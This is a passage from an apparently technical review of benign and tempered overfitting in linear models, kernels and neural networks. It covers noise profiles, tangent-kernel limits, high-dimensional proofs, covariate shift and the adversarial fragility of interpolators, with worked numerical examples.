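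Adamczak and colleagues describe a result by Donhauser and coauthors for Gaussian inputs with d = n² coordinates of variance 1, only one of which affects the labels. The minimum-Euclidean-norm interpolator keeps about 1/n of that coordinate's coefficient. For the minimum-ℓ_p-norm interpolator with p slightly above 1, the excess risk falls roughly as σ²/n, close to the best possible rate, while for ℓ_1 it falls only as σ²/ln n. Minimising a norm close to ℓ_1 favours a few large coefficients, which helps recover the signal but also concentrates the noise in fewer coordinates. A value of p slightly above 1 balances these two effects.

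The conditions of Adamczak and colleagues don't cover this case, because they require a tail so wide that fitting the residuals takes about the same norm in every direction. With such a tail, minimizing the norm no longer favors sparse signals. In the case here, the interpolator still has to recover the signal and spread the noise thinly, but which coordinates form the head depends on the true function as well as on the covariance.

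## Do neural networks overfit benignly?

In most experiments, neural networks that fit every noisy label show tempered rather than benign overfitting. The same networks come close to the lowest possible error if training stops earlier. Benign overfitting has been proved for some networks, but the known proofs require more input dimensions than training examples, and networks behave much like linear models under those conditions.

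### Noise profiles

Mallinar and colleagues trained networks on data with a fraction p of the labels flipped and measured their error on correct test labels. They plotted this error against p for increasingly large training sets to estimate each method's noise profile, which is the error it approaches at each p as the training set grows. With two balanced classes, a benign method has a profile of zero for every p below 1/2, while a catastrophic one has an error of 1/2 for any p above zero.

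Their main experiment trained a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network for images, to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. They used no weight decay or other explicit regularisation, so that the network would fit all the labels. As the training set grew, the noise profile settled on a rising curve well above zero. They saw the same pattern on the ten-class version of CIFAR-10, on zeros and ones from SVHN, and in one run with another convolutional network on a different image dataset.

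Much easier tasks gave the same result. In one, Mallinar and colleagues drew inputs uniformly from a sphere in ten dimensions and set the correct label to +1 everywhere, so the best predictor ignores the input. They trained a fully connected network with 1,024 units per layer on up to 360,000 examples. Even slight label noise kept the interpolating network from learning to always predict +1.

The classification profiles all seemed to approach a line of slope one, so a network trained with 20% of its labels flipped was wrong on about 20% of test inputs. The nearest-neighbour rule has exactly this limit because it copies one training label, and the probability that this label is wrong equals the fraction of labels flipped. It is an open question why networks would share this limit.

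### Signal first, noise later

Stopping training early moved networks from tempered toward benign behavior. When Mallinar and colleagues used cross-validation to choose the stopping point on the SVHN digits, the error approached zero as the training set grew, even with many flipped labels. On MNIST, with even and odd digits as the two classes, a fully connected network was nearly benign after one pass through the data but tempered once it interpolated.

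They also followed a regression network through training, with inputs uniform on a sphere in five dimensions and labels equal to 1 plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. Training and test error first fell together, and the test error soon came close to its minimum of 1. Once the training error dropped below 1, the network had to be fitting noise. From then on the test error rose, then levelled off at a value that hardly depended on the sample size.

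Linear regression has the same time course. If gradient descent starts from zero and takes very small steps, after time t (step size times number of steps) it has fitted a fraction 1 − e^(−μt) of the labels' component along an eigenvector of XXᵀ with eigenvalue μ. In the running example of five strong and 10,000 weak directions, five of these eigenvalues are about 100 and the other 95 are about 1. At t = 0.1, the model has fitted practically all of the first five components, which contain the signal, but only about 10% of the others, which are mostly noise. Ridge regression with a penalty of 1/t = 10 would have fitted 91% and 9%. Early stopping therefore works much like a ridge penalty, and a ridge penalty that stays fixed as n grows makes kernel regression benign.

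In some networks, the test loss later falls again. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained fully connected networks of three sizes on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels changed. The largest learned the correct labels in the first 100 epochs. It then fitted the wrong ones, and its test loss rose until about epoch 7,000, then fell until training ended at epoch 100,000. The two smaller networks fitted the noise about as well, but their test loss did not fall a second time.

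Kubo and colleagues call the final state of the largest network benign overfitting, but their evidence doesn't establish that under the definition used here. The error fell from a peak at one sample size, which doesn't show that it approaches the lowest possible error. Their measurements inside the networks are more informative. For images of the same class, the average activations of correctly and wrongly labelled examples grew apart during training, mostly in the layers near the output. Correctly classified test images stayed close to the correctly labelled group. This separation looks a little like the one between the head and tail of a covariance spectrum, but in features that the network has learned.

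### The tangent kernel, and where it fails

The formal link between networks and kernels comes from a linear approximation. Write f(x; θ) for a network's output and θ₀ for its initial weights. For weights close to θ₀,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)ᵀ(θ − θ₀)

where ∇f is the gradient with respect to the weights. The right side is linear in θ, with ∇f(x; θ₀) as the input vector. The inner product of two such vectors is the neural tangent kernel. Jacot and coauthors showed in 2018 that in a suitable limit of infinite width the weights move so little that this kernel stays fixed, and training to convergence becomes ridgeless kernel regression.

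The tangent kernels of fully connected ReLU networks (whose units output max(0, z)) have power-law spectra, so the kernel theorem predicts tempered overfitting. Mallinar and colleagues call their experiment with the constant function "heuristically consistent" with this prediction, though the theorem does not cover that experiment.

The agreement covers the regime but apparently not the amount. A ten-dimensional sphere has a nine-dimensional surface, so the predicted noise part is σ²/9. Flipped ±1 labels have mean 1 − 2p and variance 4p(1 − p). If the kernel's prediction at a new input were Gaussian, with that mean and a ninth of that variance, its sign would be wrong this often:

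| Labels flipped | Kernel estimate | Profile of slope one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 10% |
| 20% | 1.2% | 20% |
| 30% | 10% | 30% |
| 40% | 27% | 40% |

At low noise, the networks did far worse than this estimate. The Gaussian-feature assumption is unreliable in a fixed dimension, so part of the gap may come from error in the formula.

In networks of ordinary width, the gradients change during training, and so does the tangent kernel, which is computed from them. The final kernel's spectrum therefore depends on the training labels, including the wrong ones. The theorems in the earlier sections assume that the spectrum depends only on the inputs, so they don't apply to the final kernel.

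### One input, two kinds of training

A ReLU network with one hidden layer and a single input illustrates the difference. With a fixed tangent kernel, the noise part of its error should settle at (2/3)σ², as noted earlier. Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2023) prove in *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* that the squared error goes to infinity when the same kind of network, with no limit on the number of units, interpolates the data with the smallest possible sum of squared weights. No kernel has this interpolator as its minimum-norm solution.

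The fitted curve is piecewise linear, and minimising the weights limits the total change in its slope. If the penalty leaves out the units' bias terms, joining the points with straight lines is one of several solutions. If the penalty includes the biases, it favours the solutions with fewer kinks. Where the joined lines would bend the same way at two neighbouring points, the network may instead extend the line segments on either side until they meet, creating a spike.

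If the gap under the spike has length ℓ, and the gaps on either side have lengths a and b, the spike's height is about σℓ/max(a, b). A tall spike therefore needs two very short gaps. The chance that both are shorter than a fraction t of the typical gap is about t². The average q-th power of the error then behaves like

∫ t^(−q) · 2t dt, near t = 0

which is finite for q < 2 and infinite for q ≥ 2. This agrees with the theorems of Joshi and colleagues: for absolute error (q = 1) overfitting is tempered, with high probability, and for squared error it is catastrophic. Squared error is right at the boundary. Among n points the smallest t is about 1/√n, so by this estimate the squared error grows only like σ² ln n, and a simulation could easily make it look tempered.

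The classification also depends on how the inputs are spaced and whether the regimes are defined by expected error. On evenly spaced inputs, spikes at most double the height of the curve, so overfitting is tempered for every q. On random inputs, the expected error is infinite even for q = 1, because the network extends its first and last segments beyond the data, and these can be extremely steep. Mallinar and coauthors define the regimes by expected error, so they would call this case catastrophic too. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the definitions need refining.

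It is unclear how closely gradient descent follows this minimum-norm solution in regression, although earlier experiments found similar spikes in networks trained with gradient descent.

In classification, the height of a spike matters little because only the sign of the output determines the class. Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2023), in *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, study networks with one hidden layer trained on the logistic or exponential loss. The correct label is always +1, and each training label is flipped with probability p. Once such a network's predictions match all the training labels, including the flipped ones, idealised gradient descent moves its weights towards the direction of a stationary point of a constrained minimisation problem. The problem is to find the shortest weight vector for which yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 on every training example.

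For inputs spread uniformly over an interval, the limiting error on correct labels provably lies between constant multiples of p⁵ and √p at any stationary point of the problem. At a local minimum, it is proportional to p. If a flipped label has correctly labelled neighbours, the network's output there runs in a straight line from −1 at the flipped point to +1 at the next point, so the network is wrong on half of the gap between them. These results don't depend on the number of units, provided there are enough to fit the data.

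### Proofs of benign overfitting in high dimension

*Benign Overfitting without Linearity* (Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, 2022) proves that a two-layer network can fit noisy labels perfectly and still reach the best achievable error rate. The proof assumes that the inputs form two well-separated clusters, and it allows an adversary to corrupt a constant fraction of the labels. According to Mallinar and colleagues, it also requires the sample size to grow no faster than the input dimension.

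A follow-up by Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions*, gives a more general proof and makes the connection to linear models explicit. When the training inputs are nearly at right angles to one another, a network of leaky ReLU units, which have a small slope when their input is negative, classifies much as a linear classifier does. Both behave like a nearly uniform average of the training examples.

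For the average itself, a short calculation shows why it can fit noise harmlessly. Take Gaussian clusters centred on μ and −μ with variance 1 in each of d directions, and let

θ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

At a training input, the example's own term adds about d/n in favour of its label, right or wrong. A new input has no such term. There, the signal contributes (1 − 2p)‖μ‖², and random overlaps contribute about √(d/n). So the classifier fits the flipped labels and still predicts well if

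√(d/n) ≪ ‖μ‖² ≪ d/n

which requires d to be much larger than n. With 100 examples in 100,000 dimensions, ‖μ‖² = 200 and 10% of labels flipped, an example's own term is about 1,000, the signal 160, and the random part about 34. The tail absorbs noise in the same way in linear regression.

Kornowski and colleagues find a similar split for their constant function when the inputs are uniform on a sphere and d exceeds about n² log n, which again makes the inputs nearly orthogonal. If the bias terms contributed little, the network would need separate weights for each of the roughly (1 − p)n positive examples, and the squared length of the weights would grow with that number. A large positive bias fits all of these examples at once, so only the pn flipped examples must be fitted individually. For small p, this makes the squared length much smaller. At a new input, the individual corrections nearly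 vanish, so the bias determines the prediction, which is correct. The error falls exponentially as d grows.

This proof assumes that p is below some constant and that the norm of the weights is within a constant factor of the smallest possible. That factor may be larger when p is smaller. If training only reaches some stationary point, the theorem for a network with m hidden units and fixed output weights requires d to exceed about n⁴m⁴ and p to be below about 1/m².

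The argument depends on the biases. Without them, a network with two hidden units that fits even one flipped label is wrong on at least half of all inputs. One unit must lower the output, so at most one can raise it, and that unit is off on half the sphere.

For dimensions between one and n², Kornowski and colleagues relied on experiments. With 500 and 2,000 training examples, the noise profile moved gradually from a line towards zero as the dimension rose. With 500 examples, they went up to 10,000 dimensions, far below n² = 250,000. At 10,000 dimensions, the error was already low for small p but still well above zero for p near 1/2. Changing the network's width from 50 to 3,000 units made almost no difference.

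Convolutional networks can also switch between regimes. Cao, Chen and colleagues prove in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) that the signal-to-noise ratio of the inputs determines whether the test loss becomes arbitrarily small or stays above a constant, with a sharp transition between the two. *Benign Overfitting for Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) extends the result to ReLU units and flipped labels, and gives exact conditions for the test error to be close to the noise rate.

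### Networks chosen by size or at random

Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024) point out in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* that all these benign results need an input dimension larger than the sample size. Their own theorems cover deep networks in the more usual case of a smaller input dimension, but with unusual ways of choosing the weights. The inputs are strings of d bits, the weights are 0 or 1, and each unit outputs 0 or 1. A fixed "teacher" network gives the correct labels, and noise flips a fraction p of them. The learner picks either the smallest network of a given depth (at least 16) that fits all the labels, or a random network from all those of a given size that fit them.

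If the flips are independent of the inputs, both choices are tempered, with a limiting error of 2p(1 − p) on noisy test labels. The error on correct labels is then p, which gives the same line of slope one as in the experiments. The sample size must be well above d² log d. It must also be well below 2^(d/2), even for evenly spread inputs, because a larger sample would contain the same input with conflicting labels. For 50 bits, the range is roughly 14,000 to 34 million examples, ignoring constants.

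The argument counts bits. Recording which of n labels are flipped takes about n·H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Harel and colleagues construct a network that stores the flips in about that many one-bit weights, so the smallest interpolator can't be much larger. But a network that is right on all n training examples and wrong on a fraction q of new ones must contain at least log₂(1/(1 − q)) bits per example about the training set. Therefore

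q ≤ 1 − 2^(−H(p))

even if the noise depends on the inputs. For p = 0.1 this is 28%, compared with 18% for independent flips. The covariance spectrum appears nowhere in the proof.

*Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification* (Zhu and Srebro, 2025) considers every way of ranking predictors by description length. For some rankings, even the simplest interpolator overfits catastrophically at any noise level. Ranking by network size avoids this because networks can store flipped labels with little increase in size.

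*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) extends the analysis of random interpolators to ReLU networks with continuous weights. It considers a network of width W and depth D whose weights are drawn uniformly from all those that fit the data, and assumes that a much narrower network, of width w, computes the true function. If the n training examples contain no noise, the fraction of new inputs on which the random network is noticeably wrong is at most about wWD/n, times the narrow network's depth and logarithmic factors. The random network has about W²D weights, so this bound can be small even when there are more weights than examples.

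The explanation lies in how much of the weight space good and bad interpolators occupy. A network that is wrong on a fraction t of inputs fits n noiseless examples with probability only about e^(−tn), so bad interpolators are rare. Good ones are comparatively common because the narrow network fits inside the large one in many ways. Once the surplus units are switched off, most of their weights can take any value.

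If a fraction ε of the labels is corrupted, the bound becomes roughly Wε. Madhow and Wang describe this as tempered overfitting, but it's an upper bound, so the error could be much smaller. The bound is also weak for wide networks: with W = 100 and 10% of labels corrupted, Wε is 10, but the error can't exceed 1. The bound holds at chosen sample sizes and eventually grows like log n. They acknowledge that nobody could train a network with this rule, and use it to separate the architecture's effect from the optimiser's.

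### Transformers and larger models

Mallinar and colleagues left large-scale experiments to future work, and there is still little evidence on transformers, the architecture of current language models. In *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*, Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026) ask whether a model can fit wrong labels among the examples in its prompt and still classify a new input correctly. This differs from fitting wrong labels during training because the model's weights don't change.

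Chandrupatla and colleagues mainly study a simplified transformer with a single trained matrix M. It predicts the sign of μ̂ᵀMx, where μ̂ is the average of yᵢxᵢ over the examples in the prompt. They report a benign case with 20 examples in 1,000 dimensions and 20% label noise, and a case that isn't benign with 1,500 dimensions and 30% noise. Apart from M, the predictor is the same average as in the calculation above, so the linear theory would lead us to expect success when d is much larger than n. They also tested two language models, gpt-4o-mini and TinyLlama-1.1B, on small synthetic tasks, but without adding label noise. Their study therefore doesn't show whether a full transformer that has fitted noisy training labels would be benign or tempered.

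### The same phenomenon or a different one?

There is a good case that the linear theory explains what happens in networks. When inputs are nearly orthogonal, networks and linear classifiers fit noise through the same mechanism, as the proofs show explicitly. Very wide networks can become exactly equivalent to kernel regression. Even outside these limits, the theory correctly predicts several qualitative facts: overfitting in interpolating networks is tempered in a fixed dimension, higher dimensions reduce the damage, and early stopping prevents most of it.

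The case against is that people usually train networks on more examples than input dimensions, so the benign theorems don't apply. They also rely on the network to learn its features, which a fixed kernel cannot do. Joshi and colleagues' example shows that feature learning can change the regime. In squared error, the same architecture is tempered with the tangent kernel but catastrophic with minimum-norm training. The one theorem here that reproduces the slope-one profile for deep networks relies on counting bits.

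The second reading seems closer to the truth for networks trained in the ordinary way. The linear theory shows that fitting noise can be harmless and what makes it so, but nobody has yet derived a trained network's noise profile from a spectrum. A trained network may also reach good test accuracy on standard image data without benign overfitting. If 1% of the training labels are wrong, a profile of slope one lowers accuracy by only about one percentage point.

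## Does benign overfitting survive a change in the test inputs?

Benign overfitting can survive a moderate change in the input distribution, but in regression it gives little protection against small changes chosen to do the most damage. "Benign" describes an average over new inputs that resemble the training inputs. The minimum-norm interpolator fits the noise using directions in which such inputs hardly vary, so the noise barely affects predictions for them. The noise matters more if test inputs vary more in those directions, or if someone deliberately moves an input along them.

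### When the test distribution changes

Suppose the test inputs have a different covariance Σ̃, but labels still depend on inputs in the same way. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The fitted parameters stay the same, so only the covariance in the noise formula changes:

noise part = σ² · tr[(XXᵀ)⁻²XΣ̃Xᵀ]

If λ̃ᵢ is the test variance along the i-th training direction, that direction's contribution is multiplied by λ̃ᵢ/λᵢ. With k head directions and a training tail sum of γ, the earlier approximation becomes

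σ² · ((1/n) Σᵢ₍ᵢ≤ₖ₎ λ̃ᵢ/λᵢ + n Σᵢ₍ᵢ>ₖ₎ λᵢλ̃ᵢ/γ²)

The next table applies this to the running example, with 100 training inputs, five directions of variance 1 and 10,000 of variance 0.0001.

| Test inputs | Error from head | Error from tail |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.05σ² | 0.01σ² |
| All tail variances ten times larger | 0.05σ² | 0.1σ² |
| One tail direction raised to variance 9 | 0.05σ² | 0.1σ² |
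| Variance 1 in every direction | 0.05σ² | 100σ² |

The second and third rows agree because each tail parameter holds about the same amount of noise, so only the total test variance of the tail matters. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, prove a bound of this form for any test covariance. The training inputs need a tail with a high effective rank, but the test inputs only need a tail whose total variance isn't too large. In simulations with 10 strong and n² weak directions, they raised their measures of head or tail shift to as much as 100. Larger shifts increased the excess risk, but it still fell roughly as 1/n as n grew.

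A shift can also reduce the error. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (Mallinar, Zane and colleagues, 2024) classifies shifts as beneficial or malignant, depending partly on how overparameterised the model is. The formula above shows why overparameterisation matters. Suppose a shift halves the head variances and doubles the tail variances. In the running example, the noise part falls from 0.06σ² to about 0.045σ², because most of it came from the head. If the same tail variance were spread over only 1,000 directions, the same shift would raise the noise part from about 0.15σ² to 0.225σ².

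They found both kinds of shift for linear interpolators on real images, including blurred and noisy versions of CIFAR-10 pictures. Blurring removes fine detail, which usually has little variance, while pixel noise adds variance in every direction. They also found both kinds for fully connected networks with more input dimensions than training examples. Their theory assumes that the training and test covariances have the same principal directions, an assumption that Tang and colleagues drop.

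The signal part of the error can also grow. The interpolator misses almost all of any signal in the tail, so this error increases in proportion to the test variance there. A weak feature that hardly affected the training labels may matter a lot in a new setting.

### The length of the stored noise

The last row of the table equals the squared length of the stored noise, because with variance 1 in every direction the prediction error is just the squared parameter error. The earlier estimate of this squared length also follows directly from the formula for θ̂. The noise **ε** in the training labels adds Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹**ε** to the parameters, and the squared length of this vector is **ε**ᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹**ε**. Averaged over the noise, it is

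σ² · tr[(XXᵀ)⁻¹] ≈ nσ²/γ

because nearly all the eigenvalues of XXᵀ are about γ. In the running example, the length is about 10σ.

Moving an input by a vector δ changes a linear prediction by δᵀθ̂. The change is largest when δ points along θ̂, where it equals the length of δ times the length of θ̂. A typical input has length 2.4, yet a perturbation of length 0.1 can move the prediction by about σ through the noise fitted into θ̂ alone. A random perturbation of the same length moves the prediction by only about 0.01σ.

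The worst perturbation combines the tails of all 100 training inputs, each weighted by its residual. Moving the test input by 0.1 along a single training input's tail would change the prediction by only a tenth of that input's residual. The combination changes the prediction ten times as much because the tails are nearly orthogonal and their effects add up.

The damage doesn't depend on the units of the inputs. A typical input's tail has length √γ, so a perturbation f times that length can move the prediction by fσ√n. With 100 examples, a perturbation a tenth as long as the tail can move the prediction by σ, and with 10,000 examples a hundredth is enough.

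### A theorem about worst-case error

Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, turn this calculation into a theorem. They define adversarial risk as the expected squared distance from the true function after the worst perturbation of length at most a. For a linear predictor, it lies between

R(θ̂) + a²‖θ̂‖² and twice that amount

after averaging over the training labels. Under the conditions for benign overfitting, they prove that the ordinary excess risk goes to zero while the adversarial risk goes to infinity for any fixed a, as long as σ² is much larger than γ/n. The true function itself has bounded length, so the same perturbations change it only by a bounded amount.

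The interpolator recovers the signal only when γ/n is small, but the squared length of the stored noise is σ² divided by γ/n, so it grows as γ/n shrinks. In the earlier example with a tail sum of 100, the stored noise had a squared length of only about σ², but the model lost half of each signal coefficient.

The problem disappears without label noise, because the interpolator is then the projection of θ* onto the span of the training inputs and can't have a larger norm than θ*. Hao and Zhang extend the divergence result to two-layer networks in the tangent-kernel regime, but only when the input dimension is larger than the sample size and the width is larger than the square of the input dimension.

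### Is every interpolator vulnerable?

In a fixed dimension, interpolating noisy data harms predictions once perturbations can reach the training inputs. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, consider every interpolator of noisy data from a smooth function. With n training inputs in d dimensions, about nr^d of them lie within a distance r of a test input, ignoring constants. An attacker can move the test input onto one of them, where the interpolator must return a noisy label.

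For small r, this adds an error of order nr^d. When r reaches n^(−1/d), the typical distance between neighbours, the worst-case error over smooth functions no longer goes to zero. For larger r it grows like log(nr^d), because the attacker can choose the largest of many noise values. More data therefore makes an interpolator less robust to a perturbation of fixed size, which Peng and Yang call a "curse of sample size".

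They also allow the model to miss each label by up to some δ. When perturbations are at least as large as the typical distance between neighbours, δ must grow roughly like √(log n) to restore the best possible rate. The largest of n Gaussian noise values also grows like √(log n), so with a δ that large the model needn't fit the noise.

In one of their simulations, with 80 points on an interval of length 4, a singular-kernel interpolator had a median squared error of 0.093 on ordinary test inputs, compared with 0.072 for a local polynomial method that doesn't interpolate. When the test inputs were perturbed by up to 0.05, the interpolator's error rose to 0.827 and the local polynomial method's to 0.158. On average, two training inputs lie within 0.05 of a test input.

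Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) had earlier found the same mechanism in classification, in *How benign is benign overfitting?*. They assume that much of the data lies in a limited number of small balls, each containing one class. With enough training data, every ball contains a wrongly labelled example. A classifier that fits all the labels is then wrong somewhere close to every input in those balls.

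They tested this on a task built from one MNIST image of a zero and one of a one. Each of 4,000 training examples was a copy of one of these images plus Gaussian pixel noise, and they flipped some of the labels. With enough pixel noise, a fully connected network could fit every label. Over a range of flip rates, its ordinary test error stayed close to zero while its error under attack rose sharply. In the network's learned features, most of the successful adversarial examples lay near wrongly labelled training examples. Far fewer adversarial examples succeeded early in training, before the network had fitted the wrong labels.

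This explanation is less convincing in high dimensions. In *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, Paleka and Sanyal (2022) remove the assumption about balls, but they estimate that their theorem would need about 10⁷⁸⁴ examples to explain what happens on MNIST with 50,000. They also show that this huge requirement isn't just a weakness of the proof, because on a sphere in d dimensions some classifier can fit 1.01^d noisy labels and still resist small perturbations at almost every input. This is possible because the training points are so far apart.

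A linear interpolator can't do this, because it applies the same parameter vector everywhere and so can't confine a wrong label's effect to one neighbourhood. A perturbation that raises one prediction raises all of them by the same amount. In high dimensions, the vulnerability therefore comes from how the model stores noise, not from interpolation alone. Paleka and Sanyal also find that real human labelling errors harm robustness less than random flips at the same rate.

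Classification can be more robust than regression, because a change in the prediction matters only if it changes the sign. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) proves that an adversarially trained linear classifier can fit noisy labels and still have nearly optimal ordinary and adversarial risk under moderate perturbations.

The two-cluster example from the previous section shows how this is possible. The averaging classifier's weight vector has length 34, and its output on a typical input is 160 with the correct sign, so a perturbation needs a length of almost 5 to change the sign. With perturbations of length 2, the classifier would still be wrong on only about 0.3% of inputs. The best classifier would tolerate perturbations of length about 14, so fitting the noise removes roughly two thirds of that tolerance without making the classifier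 fragile.

### What a ridge penalty costs

A ridge penalty shortens the stored noise but also shrinks the signal. Let P be the penalty plus the tail sum γ, and suppose the head directions have variance 1. If P is well below n, then approximately

- the noise stored in the tail has squared length nσ²γ/P²;
- the model loses a fraction (P/n)² of the signal's variance.

Their product is σ²γ/n for every penalty, so reducing one increases the other. In the running example the product is only 0.01σ², so both can still be small.

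| Ridge penalty | Largest shift from stored noise, perturbation of 0.1 | Signal variance lost | Noise part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0σ | 0.01% | 0.06σ² |
| 1 | 0.5σ | 0.04% | 0.05σ² |
| 9 | 0.1σ | 0.8% | 0.04σ² |
| 99 | 0.015σ | 25% | 0.01σ² |

If the signal's variance equals σ², a penalty of 9 makes the model ten times less sensitive and slightly lowers its error on ordinary inputs. With a much stronger signal, the same penalty would raise that error.

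Hao and Zhang prove that there can be a trade-off between adversarial risk and ordinary risk. Their theorem assumes that the eigenvalues and the true parameters decay slowly and that the noise is neither too weak nor too strong. Under those conditions, for every positive ridge penalty, either the adversarial risk diverges or the ordinary risk is larger than that of the ridgeless solution by an unbounded factor.

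The theorem only compares rates, though they conclude from it that the two risks can't both be small. With a penalty of nm, the squared length of the fitted noise is at most about σ² · tr(Σ)/(nm²). If tr(Σ)/n goes to zero, m can go to zero slowly enough that this bound does too. For θ* of bounded length, the ordinary excess risk then also goes to zero, but more slowly than without the penalty.

The same trade-off limits ridge regression under a large covariate shift. Tang and colleagues study a case where the training data have about √n weak directions, each with variance about 1/√n, and every direction has variance 1 at test time. The tail sum is then constant, so the product above is of order 1/n, and the error can't fall faster than 1/√n whatever the penalty. In their simulation, the error with the best ridge penalty fell as n^(−0.48).

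Principal component regression, which estimates the strong directions (the head) and fits only those, reached a rate of n^(−0.99). It sets the parameters outside the estimated head to zero, so it fits no noise there. But it needs a clear gap between head and tail, and the signal must lie in the head.

Adversarial training is another way to avoid fitting some of the noise. When Sanyal and colleagues randomised 15% of the MNIST labels, an ordinary network fitted them all, while an adversarially trained one failed to fit 997 training examples, 994 of which had randomised labels. About 8,000 labels must have been wrong, so the adversarially trained network still fitted most of them. Adversarial training also fails to fit some rare but correctly labelled examples, which lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

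Some labelled data from the new setting can correct part of the model. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, choose parameters that fit the new data exactly and are otherwise as close as possible to those of the old data's interpolator. In directions that the new inputs don't cover, the model keeps the old parameters, including the noise stored in them. Its error from noise is therefore always larger than that of an interpolator trained on the new data alone, but the signal kept from the old data can more than make up for this.

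### What a user can measure

Neither held-out data from the training source nor generalised cross-validation can reveal either problem, because both estimate the error on inputs like the training ones. But a user can check for covariate shift with unlabelled test inputs. Label noise causes an error at an input x equal to σ² times the sum of the squared weights on the training labels. For the interpolator, these weights are (XXᵀ)⁻¹Xx, or **K**⁻¹**k**(x) with a kernel, where **k**(x) lists the similarities between x and the training inputs.

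In the running example, this sum averages about 0.06 for ordinary new inputs and 0.15 after the tenfold rise in tail variance. At a training input it is exactly 1. A user can compare the average for new inputs with the average for held-out ones, and look separately at inputs with unusually high values. This detects only the noise part of the error, because finding missing signal in the tail requires labels.

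The length of θ̂ measures how sensitive a linear model is to worst-case perturbations of its input. Some of that length may come from the true function, so it helps to refit with a ridge penalty. If the length drops sharply while the held-out error hardly changes, most of it probably came from fitting noise. For a kernel model or a network, the size of the prediction's gradient with respect to the input measures this sensitivity, but only for very small perturbations. Testing larger ones requires running an adversarial attack, because the gradient at a test input may not reveal a narrow spike nearby.
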